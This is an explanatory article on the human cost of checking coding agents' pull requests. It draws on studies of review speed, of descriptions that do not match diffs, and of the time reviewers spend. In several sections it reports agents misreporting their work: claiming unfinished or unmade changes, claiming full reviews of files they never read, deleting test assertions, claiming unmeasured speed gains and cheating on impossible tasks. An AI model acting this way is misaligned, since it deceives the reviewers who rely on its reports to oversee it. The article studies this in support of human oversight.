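# The verification tax: what it costs people to check coding agents' work, and how that cost grows

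## What does a person check when a coding agent hands over its work?

A coding agent is an AI system that takes an instruction in ordinary language, edits a software project's files, runs commands to test its edits, and returns the change with an account of what it did. GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. Both the change and the account can contain errors, so a person usually decides whether to accept the work. The verification tax is the effort people spend checking that the work matches the request and the agent's account, including any rework that checking leads to.

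### A small task from instruction to merge

In *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026), Stephen Toub of Microsoft describes hundreds of changes that the agent proposed to the core of .NET, Microsoft's platform for building and running programs. Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot, so this is a company's account of its own product, but it is detailed and includes the failures.

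One task began when a colleague of Toub's found a bug in the code that decodes Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. If the text contained blank spaces and the program had set aside only a little memory for the result, the decoder wrongly reported that the memory was too small. The colleague filed an issue in the project's list of bugs and requests, gave steps to reproduce the error, and suggested a likely cause. A few minutes later, Toub assigned the issue to the agent.

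An agent of this kind works on a branch, a separate line of the project where edits leave the main code alone, and saves its edits as commits. According to GitHub's glossary, a commit is like saving a file, except that each save gets its own identifier and usually a short message about what changed. Comparing two commits produces a diff, which shows exactly which lines were added, removed or altered. For the Base64 fault, the agent added one missing condition and a few automated tests, which are short programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers.

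The agent then submits its work as a pull request (PR), a proposed change that people review before anyone merges it into the project's main code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a PR gathers the description and discussion, the commits, the diff and the results of automated checks in one place. For those checks, the project's own machines build the changed software and run its tests, which is called continuous integration (CI). The agent report consists of the PR description, the commit messages and any claim that the tests pass. The agent writes this report, but software computes the diff from the files themselves, so the report may not match the diff.

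Reviewers of the Base64 change asked for more tests, the agent added them, and the team merged the PR. The colleague who had found the fault later noticed variants of it, reopened the issue and opened a second PR. The agent's fix was correct and stayed as it was, but it covered only the case in the issue, and the reviewers had missed the variants even though they had asked for more tests.

Sometimes the request itself is a mistake. Another issue asked .NET to reject certain search patterns it had been accepting. The agent made the change neatly and altered the existing tests to match. When Toub read the altered tests, he saw that they had recorded a deliberate design decision, and he closed both the PR and the issue. Passing tests could not have shown this, because the agent had changed them to fit the request.

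In both cases the agent worked unattended and returned a finished change. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* contrasts this with sessions in a programmer's editor, where the person and the AI work side by side. Someone who watches live can stop a wrong turn early but has to stay attentive throughout. Toub prefers live agents for work that needs planning and discussion, and unattended ones for tasks with little ambiguity. Decisions in a live session are lost unless someone commits them, whereas an unattended agent's steps appear in commits and logs. Even with unattended agents, some checking now happens before a PR exists. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that users can read the full diff and send the agent back to work before opening one. A study that measures time only from when the PR opens will miss that effort.

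### What code review was for

Before agents wrote code, programmers reviewed one another's changes partly to find defects. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, adds that reviews spread knowledge, gave the team collective ownership of the code, and taught junior engineers how experienced colleagues think. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, also lists organisational accountability among the functions of review. GitHub applied a version of this to its agent in the 2025 preview rules in *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, under which the person who had assigned a task could not approve the result if the project required approvals. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, says the old arrangement worked because experienced engineers read code faster than their junior colleagues wrote it. Reviews did not pile up, and people learned how the whole system fitted together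 by reading one another's changes. The author had also understood the change before anyone else saw it, whereas the reviewer of an agent's pull request may be the first person to work out why the code is the way it is.

### The parts of the verification tax

Some of the effort comes before there is anything to read, because a person has to instruct the agent and wait for it. The .NET team found that vague descriptions of a fault led to vague fixes, and began to spend time on writing issues well, even those they would hand to the agent minutes later. The team also had to wait 20 minutes or more for a full build of the software at the start of every task. After they dropped that step in January 2026, exchanges that had taken at least half an hour took minutes. In *Balancing AI tensions*, an analysis for DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, Baolin and Harvey separate "prompting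 overhead" from "verification overhead". This distinction works for the first instruction, which any delegated task needs, but less well for a follow-up instruction, which a person writes because checking showed that the first result was wrong.

A reviewer reads both the agent's report and the diff. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* recommends a ten-minute routine, though that time is a vendor's advice and not a measurement. The reviewer judges from the list of files how complex the change is, looks for edits that weaken the automated checks, and searches the project for existing code that the agent has duplicated. The next step, which takes the longest, is to follow the most important piece of logic from input to output. Finally, for any substantial change, the reviewer requires a test that fails on the old code.

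The person also has to read the tests. Tests made up 65.7% of the lines the agent added in the .NET project's merged PRs, and Toub warns that an agent can write tests that treat an existing fault as correct behaviour. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues more generally that when an AI system writes both the code and its tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the person must also judge whether they capture what someone wanted.

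Running the code is a separate part of checking it, and in some groups the main part. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that 52.8% of scientists who program with AI assistants described running the code as a way of checking it, 19.4% described reading it, and 2.8% mentioned a test suite. Professional teams have more tools for running and testing code, but these have gaps. The .NET team's agent ran only on Linux, so a person had to run Windows code or wait for CI to run it. The team also refuses to merge any change meant to improve speed without benchmark results, because the agent sometimes claimed improvements it had not measured.

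Reviewers report that they check differently when the author is an AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 70.9% said they would ask for clarification of difficult logic in human-written PRs, compared with 50.0% for AI-written ones, and 50.9% said they scrutinize AI-written code more strictly. These self-reports are consistent with Osmani's point that reviewers lose an author who can explain what the code is for.

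If the change falls short, the reviewer can ask for rework or fix it by hand. Toub examined 529 merged agent PRs with an intact history. About 30% needed no further commits after a person first commented, and about 37% needed four or more. People had added their own commits to 52% of the merged agent PRs, often because making a correction was quicker than explaining it. By comparison, somebody other than the author had added commits to 10% of PRs by human authors. Toub cautions that people and agents received different kinds of task, so the gap does not isolate the effect of using an agent.

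The last part of the work comes after the merge, when someone has to find, trace and fix any escaped defects, which are faults that passed review and reached the merged code. By then, they may have harmed users. This work is hard to measure. The .NET team later reverted, or undid, 3 of its 535 merged agent PRs (0.6%), compared with 0.8% of all other merged PRs, a difference too small to be meaningful. Revert counts also leave out faults that nobody noticed or that were fixed without withdrawing the change, such as the leftover variants of the Base64 fault, which a second PR fixed.

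The effort of reading is the hardest to see in the records. A human review counts as substantive if it has at least one written comment, and a human approval with no comment is a silent approval. A silent approval looks the same in the record whether the reviewer studied the diff for twenty minutes or never opened it. Of the 529 PRs, 62 drew no human comment, and nearly all of those were simple changes. An AI system also reviews every PR in the .NET project, but this automated review adds to the verification tax only through the time people spend reading and answering its comments.

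### Other uses of the phrase

The phrase "verification tax" is older than coding agents. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) uses it for a fee that people pay when they hire other people's computers to carry out a calculation. The fee pays for others to check the calculation, and the paper puts the necessary amount at 500% to 5000% of the calculation's cost. *The Verification Tax* (2026) uses the phrase for the labelled data that an auditor needs to certify how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The amount needed can exceed all the data available.

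Writers on software stay closer to the everyday meaning. Baolin and Harvey, drawing on 1,110 written survey answers from Google engineers, use "verification tax" for the time that people save writing code and then spend auditing it. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, uses a related term, "verification debt", for the understanding that a human author gains while writing code and that a reviewer of machine-written code has to rebuild.

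Bhati turns the tax into a ratio:

verification tax = (automated checks + review + security analysis + rework) ÷ cost of generating the change

Because every term is a cost, the ratio mixes machine time with human time and changes with the price of AI. If a change costs $6 to generate and $60 to check, the ratio is 10. If the price of running the model then halves, the ratio doubles to 20, even though people do the same amount of work. Bhati's introduction also counts escaped defects as part of the tax, but the formula leaves them out. Measuring human effort in hours would remove the effect of AI prices, but it wouldn't solve the problem of escaped defects, because nobody knows on the day of the merge how many hours a hidden fault will take up.

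### Hours, waiting time and merged changes

Studies of agents report three quantities that are easy to confuse: the hours people spend, the time a change waits, and the number of changes a team merges. For an example of all three, consider a cross-country flight on 6 January 2026, during which Toub opened nine agent PRs using only a phone. Toub estimated that each needed 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, or 5 to 9 hours of work for colleagues in total. Three of the nine were still open a week later. The team eventually merged seven and closed the other two.

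Only the estimate of 5 to 9 hours measures the verification tax. The week of waiting includes both work and time in the queue. A PR can sit for days and then take 15 minutes of somebody's attention, and Toub says that reviewers had not got to some of these. The count of seven measures output, and it treats changes of very different sizes alike: the smallest of the nine PRs added 25 lines and the largest added more than 8,000.

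A low count of merged PRs can result from a shortage of reviewers. Of the 253 agent PRs that the .NET project closed without merging over ten months, 112 were expired or abandoned drafts. Toub describes these mainly as finished work that nobody reviewed within the 30 days allowed, so counting them as agent failures would mistake a lack of review time for bad code.

Waiting time is most often used as a measure of effort. Osmani cites the analytics company Faros AI's finding that median review duration rose by 441.5% as teams moved from low to high use of AI, and takes it as a sign that recovering an agent's intent is slow, hard work. That may be true, but the figure measures elapsed time, which could rise because changes wait longer in a queue, even if reviewers spend no longer on each one. GitHub's usage metrics for companies with Copilot's agent have the same limit. They include the number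 of PRs created and merged and the median time to merge, but not the hours people spent checking.

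## How often does an agent's report differ from its diff?

How often agents' reports are found to differ from their work depends on what researchers compare. In the largest study, about 2% of agent PRs had a description that clearly did not match the diff. Other researchers checked each claim in agents' reports against the record of what the agent had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of reports.

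### Kinds of mismatch

Agents sometimes report work that is missing from the diff. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between developers and their agents. In one conversation, the agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them, a button on a chart, it had loaded the tooltip code without attaching it to the button.

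Other descriptions leave out changes in the diff. For instance, a PR might describe a bug fix without mentioning that it also changes how long users stay logged in. A reviewer who works from the description can notice that promised work is missing, but has no reason to look for an unmentioned change.

An agent can also make tests pass by weakening them. A test usually contains an assertion, a line that states the expected result. Without it, the test can pass even if the result is wrong. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found that four coding agents in an experiment removed 101 assertion lines from existing test files. The agents didn't mark any tests to be skipped, and their versions of the tests never passed when the project's original tests failed. The deletions therefore probably hid no broken code, but a reviewer who saw one in a diff would still have to work out why the agent made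 it.

The most common problem in the conversations Yang and colleagues studied was agents reporting partial work as complete. One user wanted a drop-down list of domains instead of text boxes. The agent changed one form, confirmed that the software still built, and reported "All changes are in place", although other controls on the same page still used text boxes.

Code can also pass its tests and still not do what the user wanted. Another agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging on startup. The new version passed a test in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user it should start normally. But the test had used a simple stand-in for the plugin's host program, and the plugin hung again when the user tried the real one.

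Reading the diff would not expose every false claim. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on had tested the previous version. Someone had to look at the deployment records to catch the error.

### Descriptions compared with diffs

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 PRs by five agents in public GitHub projects. They scored each PR from 0 to 1 on how well its description fitted its diff:

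score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. The file-type term checks whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, so a description of new tests loses points if the diff touches no test files. The last term checks whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix or a new feature. The researchers labelled 600 PRs by hand and used them to set a threshold of 0.61, below which they counted a PR as highly inconsistent.

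By this measure, 406 PRs (1.7%) were highly inconsistent. In the hand-labelled sample, 74.2% of the PRs the score flagged were real mismatches, but it flagged only 54.8% of all real mismatches. If the same error rates held for the whole dataset, the true share would be about 2.4%. A larger limitation is that the score does not test whether the code works as described. A PR described as a bug fix can score well if it changes a plausible file but leaves the bug in place.

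The researchers classified the mismatches in 432 PRs whose descriptions were partly or wholly wrong. In 45.4% the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, in 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was placeholder or generic text.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent PRs and 80.0% of the rest. Much of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent PRs and had only 3.4% of those accepted. Some of them may have been unfinished attempts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Without Copilot, the study's figures give acceptance rates of roughly 62% and 82%. Highly inconsistent PRs were still less likely to be accepted after the researchers controlled for agent, task type and change size, but an observational study cannot show that the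 descriptions caused the rejections.

Merged PRs with inconsistent descriptions took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. Gong and colleagues describe the difference as about 40 hours wasted per PR, but this is elapsed time, not effort, and the inconsistent PRs received fewer reviews and comments on average.

### Description style and reviewers' responses

Descriptions also differ in style. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared style with reviewers' responses in 33,596 PRs from the same collection, measuring features such as length, headings, lists, code blocks and polite phrases. OpenAI's Codex was the only agent that often used headings and lists. It also had the highest merge rate and the shortest time to a decision.

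In the table below, the mismatch rates come from Gong and colleagues and the other figures from Watanabe and colleagues.

| Agent | PRs with a clear mismatch | PRs merged | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 0.8% | 82.6% | about 1 minute |
| Cursor | 4.5% | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | 0.9% | 59.0% | about 2 hours |
| Devin | 0.4% | 53.8% | 8.9 hours |
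| GitHub Copilot | 8.7% | 43.0% | 13 hours |

Agents that described their work more accurately did not consistently get more of it merged. Devin had the lowest mismatch rate and the second-lowest merge rate, while Cursor had the second-highest rate on both measures. Cursor also received the largest share of negative comments, which Watanabe and colleagues say often concern presentation rather than whether to accept the code.

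The researchers warn that structured descriptions may simply accompany easier changes or better code, and Codex did make smaller changes than the other agents. Its median of about a minute also leaves almost no time to read a diff after the PR opens, so many of the people who merged its work must have checked it beforehand or barely checked it. A clear layout may help a reviewer understand a change sooner, but it is not evidence that the description is true.

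### Reports compared with what the agent did

Yang and colleagues used a stricter standard than Gong and colleagues. They compared the claims in 435 reports from logged sessions with the agent's recorded actions and their results. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57 of those.

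This rate is much higher than 1.7% partly because a report counts if it contains even one bad claim, however minor. For example, one agent correctly reported creating four files of pending tasks but gave the total number of tasks as 14 instead of 10. The sessions came from developers who chose to share their logs from public projects, so the rate inside companies could be different.

A separate set contained 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated how far the task had succeeded. The edits, tests and uploads behind these claims were often real, but they established less than the agent claimed.

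*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstate how much they have reviewed. The researchers asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to explain how they had scoped the review. A file counted as read if even one line found only in that file had reached the agent. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

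The researchers had planted defects in the material. Agents that left files unread but claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects they should have reported, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates do not apply to all coding work. They are relevant to automated review, in which an agent's report on someone else's code replaces a person's reading of it.

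Admissions of failure appear more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine reports that conflicted with the records, all of them claims of completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. In one of the nine, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

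### Passing tests and being mergeable

An agent can accurately report that all tests pass even when its change is unacceptable. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, which evaluates AI systems, measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests that automatically decide whether an agent has solved each one. Four maintainers from three of the projects these issues came from reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

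The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the ceiling, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to fix the original problem.

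The rejected half of these changes may still be useful. The agents had one attempt and, unlike most human authors, could not respond to comments, and METR expects better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. But the maintainers worked without the projects' usual automated checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

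Tests can also fail good code. OpenAI has pointed out that the tests attached to a real PR are sometimes too strict because they check for one particular solution. METR found little sign of this in a small sample, where the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change for only one of 27 issues.

### Whether newer models misreport less

AI companies publish some of these rates in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. By the companies' own measures, misreporting and test-gaming have fallen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, includes a test of impossible coding problems, which an agent can appear to solve only by cheating. According to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the card, Mythos Preview cheated in 37.5% of cases and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 in 45.0%. When the prompt told the models not to cheat, the rates fell to 20.0% and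 37.5%.

The fall is steeper for reports on failed work. Anthropic asked models to summarise a coding session in which tests were failing and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), which takes its figures from Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reported that the model falsely claimed less often than previous models that it had finished a task. The same card describes the model as less honest than recent Claude models when instructions push it to assert something false.

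Smyth and colleagues found much higher rates for some of the same models. Fable 5 left files unread in 53 of 100 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of those 53. The two tests measure different things. In Anthropic's test, the session already contained failing tests, and the model only had to report them. In the file reviews, nothing had visibly failed, and an honest report required the agent to keep track of what it had not done. In both the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no less likely to mislead after leaving a review incomplete.

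Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions of everyday use and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but the share of episodes involving misreporting grew, so misreports per message may still have fallen. The study leaves out false reports that the developer did not notice or did not mention.

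The evidence suggests that newer models are much less likely to deny a failure they can see, but it doesn't show that they now reliably report work they skipped.

### Why a low rate still requires checking

Suppose that 4% of an agent's reports are false, that a reviewer can't tell them from the true ones without checking, and that a ten-minute check always exposes a false report. Finding one false report then takes 25 checks on average, or 250 minutes. Checking every report is worthwhile if an undetected false one would waste more time than that.

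If a better model halves the rate to 2%, the threshold doubles to 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours. The team can reasonably skip the check on changes where a mistake would do little harm, such as a script only one person uses. A fault in payment code could cost far more than a day's work, so those changes still need checking, and each check still takes ten minutes.

A visible sign that separated false reports from true ones would reduce the work of checking. An empty diff or placeholder text is such a sign, and the *AgentSWE* results suggest that reviewers can concentrate on reports that claim success. But most reports claim success, and false ones often come with the usual evidence for it. One agent that Yang and colleagues describe passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong branch, so the PR that the user wanted updated had not changed.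 Knowing that an agent ran the tests is not enough either. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Claude Code and Codex ran them before the final message in all 288 steps that the author could examine.

Reviewers appear to have adjusted to this. In the *Plausible Is Not Enough* survey, 61.1% of practitioners said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written PR than a human-written one. If they still had doubts after a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written PR, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

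## How much human time does checking take?

Reading a typical AI-generated change takes roughly 10 to 45 minutes, if people read at the speeds that older studies recorded or recommended for human-written code. This is an estimate, because studies of agents' work rarely time reviewers. Instead, these studies count comments, rounds of review or days until the merge, and ask people what they find difficult. Most of that evidence suggests that agents' changes take more effort to check than colleagues' do, partly because agents' changes are larger.

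### Reading speeds before AI

Some of the earliest measured speeds for checking code come from IBM. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, Fagan (1976) described formal inspections in which about four people studied code separately, then met to go through its logic and find errors. For systems programming, such as parts of an operating system, people prepared at 125 lines an hour and the meeting covered 150 lines an hour. If all four prepare and attend, a thousand lines takes about 59 person-hours, not including time to fix the errors.

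Fagan called these rates conservative, and inspections of business software went faster. At the insurer Aetna, three to five people inspected a program of 4,439 statements. They prepared at 709 statements an hour and covered 539 an hour in their meetings. Inspections of the program's design and code still found 82% of the errors discovered by the end of its first six months in use.

Online tools later let reviewers comment on a change without a meeting. Smart Bear, which made one such tool, analysed 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco over ten months ending in 2006 (*The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, AgileConnection). The reviewers set their own pace, and their speeds varied widely, even on similar files. Smart Bear recommended reading no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour, reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes.

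Reviewers who read faster found fewer defects. Defects found per thousand lines also dropped sharply once a review exceeded 200 lines. Smart Bear concluded that anyone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably wasn't looking at the code. However, reviewers may also speed up when the code is simple and has few defects to find, which weakens the comparison between fast and slow reviewers.

In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers who had recorded and reviewed their own work. Reading speed affected the share of defects removed, even after the researchers controlled for the developer's ability and other factors. Developers who read 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code, but still missed many.

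### Reviews of AI-generated changes

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.52 million changes made inside one large company between April 2025 and April 2026. The researchers work at Google but do not name the company. As engineers wrote each change, the company's tools recorded which parts came from AI, so the researchers did not have to guess afterwards.

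The comparison of reviews covers only changes in C++, a programming language common in software that has to run fast. AI-generated changes drew 1.92 times as many blocking threads, which are discussions the author must resolve before submitting the change. They also drew 1.39 times as many comments overall and went through 1.24 times as many rounds of review.

These ratios do not adjust for size, and the AI-generated changes were much larger. The median one altered 89 lines in three files, compared with 33 lines in two files for human-written changes. With 2.7 times the lines and 1.39 times the comments, the AI-generated changes probably drew fewer comments per line. Reviewers may have found less to object to in each line or read each line less closely. Automated analysis gives some support to the first explanation, since it found 6% fewer correctness and safety problems per thousand lines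 in AI-generated code than in human-written code. But blocking threads rose by more than comments did, so a larger share of the discussion concerned problems that someone had to resolve.

The AI-generated category also includes autocomplete, where a person accepts short suggestions while typing. The ratios therefore describe AI-assisted work in general, not just changes an agent wrote alone.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 public GitHub projects. Each conversation was a thread of comments on a particular block of changed code. Threads had 11.8% more comments when people reviewed agents' code than when they reviewed human-written code, which averaged 1.76 comments per thread. That is about one extra comment for every five threads.

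Even that small increase may overstate the extra human work. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved people reviewing agents' code, and the count includes the agents' replies. Some exchanges did waste people's time, though. In one 16-turn thread, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its change into a separate PR. The agent offered to do so, but when the reviewer asked where the new PR was, it said it could not create PRs.

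Clarifying questions about the code or its purpose also made up a smaller share of reviewers' opening comments on agents' code (17%) than on human-written code (31%). Reviewers were more likely to give an agent a suggestion without a question or a criticism. The smaller share of questions fits the survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, where fewer reviewers said they would ask for clarification of AI-written code. A reviewer who doesn't ask has to work out the answer alone, and comment counts miss that effort.

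### What convinces a reviewer

The 239 practitioners in that survey said what most often convinces them that they have checked a PR enough to approve it, answering separately for human-written and AI-written PRs. For human-written PRs, 41.0% chose tests that cover the risky behaviour and 28.5% chose being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves. For AI-written PRs, 23.8% chose tests and 55.2% chose their own reasoning.

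That change is likely to make reviewing slower, because a reviewer can see at a glance that tests have passed but has to think through each critical case. Reviewers are also less likely to take the shortcut of trusting the code. When the logic is difficult, 52.6% said they sometimes trust a human author's reasoning, whereas 15.0% said they trust AI output if the tests pass. The share who rewrite some of the logic to check it rises from 11.1% for human-written PRs to 20.5% for AI-written ones.

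Respondents reported using an average of 2.90 methods per AI-written PR, compared with 3.03 per human-written PR, but they reported spending their time differently. When they ranked eight review activities from most to least time-consuming, running the code moved up from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written PRs to 4.91 for AI-written ones, while working out the intent from the description moved down from 2.98 to 4.01. Reasoning about difficult logic stayed at 3.18. These ranks show how people divide their time within a review, but not how long the review takes.

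Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers who use coding agents how they check the results (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). The most common answers were comparing the output with the requirements (63%), inspecting the diff (56%) and trying to understand the agent's approach (53%). Fewer relied on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%).

Of the developers, 55% had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes to several files, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Only 2% said that reviewing agents' code was generally not challenging. Although 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' output, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced. Many may still read carefully but see that they will not be able to continue as output grows.

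The survey is better evidence of what developers find hard than of how common each difficulty is. The respondents were volunteers, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished the questionnaire too quickly.

Developers in the survey also had to approve actions, such as running commands or opening files, while the agent worked. An action can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the diff. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An estimate based on the diff leaves out the time it would take to check these requests properly.

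Supervising agents can be tiring even when they reduce the workload. In the same survey, 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, but 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding.

### Why an agent's diff can take longer to judge

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 158 of the 225 people who answered an open question about approving AI-written PRs described it as harder than approving human-written ones. The most common reason, which 40.5% of the 158 gave, was that the AI lacked knowledge of the project. An agent may not know about an unwritten rule or an existing component that does the same thing as its new code, so the reviewer has to look beyond the diff to see whether the change fits the project.

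Another 29.7% mentioned unclear intent, which fits Osmani's point about losing an author who can explain the code. Reviewers also can't rely on past experience with a colleague to judge how well the author understands that part of the system. With an agent's change, one respondent wrote, "I have to figure it out myself." The person who instructed the agent may be able to help, but may not have studied the code either.

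Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, call the resulting work "reviewability debt". It builds up when a PR arrives without a clear reason for the change, evidence of testing, or a person who will maintain it. A correct change can carry much more of this debt than an unfinished one whose author explains the aim and says which parts are uncertain.

In about 15% of the reviews in the Cisco study, authors had annotated their code beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. Smart Bear examined 300 of the reviews and concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, rather than that the notes had made reviewers less critical. An agent can also write detailed notes, but a reviewer cannot assume that it found and fixed mistakes while writing them.

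Polished code can also take longer to review carefully. A reviewer can sometimes tell where a colleague was unsure because the code there is untidy, but an agent's code can look equally polished throughout. The reviewer then has to read more of the diff closely. Of the 158 respondents, 29.1% said that AI-written code looked right but contained hidden errors or false assumptions.

Some of the extra time may come from suspicion rather than from the code itself. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, found that practitioners spent longer on code labelled as written by a language model than on unlabelled code, but their eye movements did not show that they read it more thoroughly. Longer reviews are therefore weak evidence that people check agents' work better.

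Larger changes add to all of these difficulties because there is more to understand and there are more places for a fault. They don't necessarily come with much more explanation. In Tran and colleagues' data, the median AI-generated change was 2.7 times as long as the median human-written one, but its description was only about 6% longer.

### An estimate in minutes and hours

Dividing the size of a change by a reading speed gives a rough time for one careful reading. The sizes in the table below come from Tran and colleagues. The fastest speed, 500 lines an hour, is the upper limit Smart Bear recommended after the Cisco study. The middle speed, 200 lines an hour, is the rate Kemerer and Paulk tested. The slowest, 125 lines an hour, is the rate at which Fagan had people prepare to inspect systems code.

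| Change | Lines | At 500 lines an hour | At 200 lines an hour | At 125 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median human-written | 33 | 4 minutes | 10 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Median AI-generated | 89 | 11 minutes | 27 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Large AI-generated (a quarter are larger) | 230 | 28 minutes | 69 minutes | 110 minutes |

GitHub suggests ten minutes for reviewing an agent's PR. At the middle reading speed, that is enough time to read the median human-written change, but little more than a third of the median AI-generated one. Toub estimated 30 to 60 minutes for each of the nine PRs opened on a flight, which is closer to the times at slower reading speeds. Whether a 27-minute check is worthwhile depends on how long the task would have taken without the agent.

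For a team, the same calculation starts from the number of lines changed in a week. Suppose ten developers receive 60 AI-generated changes a week and one person reads each change in full.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 60 | Assumed |
| Lines per change | 89 | Measured median for AI-generated C++ changes at one company |
| People reading each change | 1 | Assumed |
| Lines read per hour | 500, 200 or 125 | Older studies of human-written code, assumed to apply to agents' code |

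The team has to read 60 × 89 = 5,340 lines. That takes about 11 hours a week at the fastest speed, 27 hours at the middle speed and 43 hours at the slowest, or 1.1 to 4.3 hours per developer.

The real figure could easily be higher. A few very large changes can raise the average well above the median, and if the average change had 178 lines, all three totals would double. Having a second person read every change would double them again. The estimate also leaves out time spent running the code, writing comments, waiting for corrections and reading the revised version.

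Reviewers can save time by skimming routine parts of a change or by having an AI system explain it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 people, 79% used AI to understand PRs or guide their reviews. But 89% said they check whether AI comments on a PR are valid, which uses up some of the time saved.

In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 84% of the engineers who responded spent up to five hours a week reviewing code. If all ten developers in the example spent five hours each, they could read 10,000 lines a week at the middle speed. That is enough for about 112 median AI-generated changes, or 11 per developer. At the pace of Toub's flight, one day of a developer's changes could take up most of their weekly share of the team's reading time. This helps explain why most developers in the survey by Wu and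 colleagues thought line-by-line review could not keep up.

A team cannot check an estimate like this against its merge times, because those include time in the queue. Merge times also differ between settings in ways that are a poor guide to effort. AI-generated changes took 1.19 times as long to merge in the data from Tran and colleagues, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that AI-written PRs also waited longer for review at a company that had set out to double its output. In public projects, agents' PRs often merge sooner than human-written ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found a shorter median time to merge for agents' PRs in every month it covered, but a smaller share of them received any review. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' PRs also merged faster on average, although those from four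 of the five agents drew more comments than human-written PRs.

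## When does checking cost more than the agent saves?

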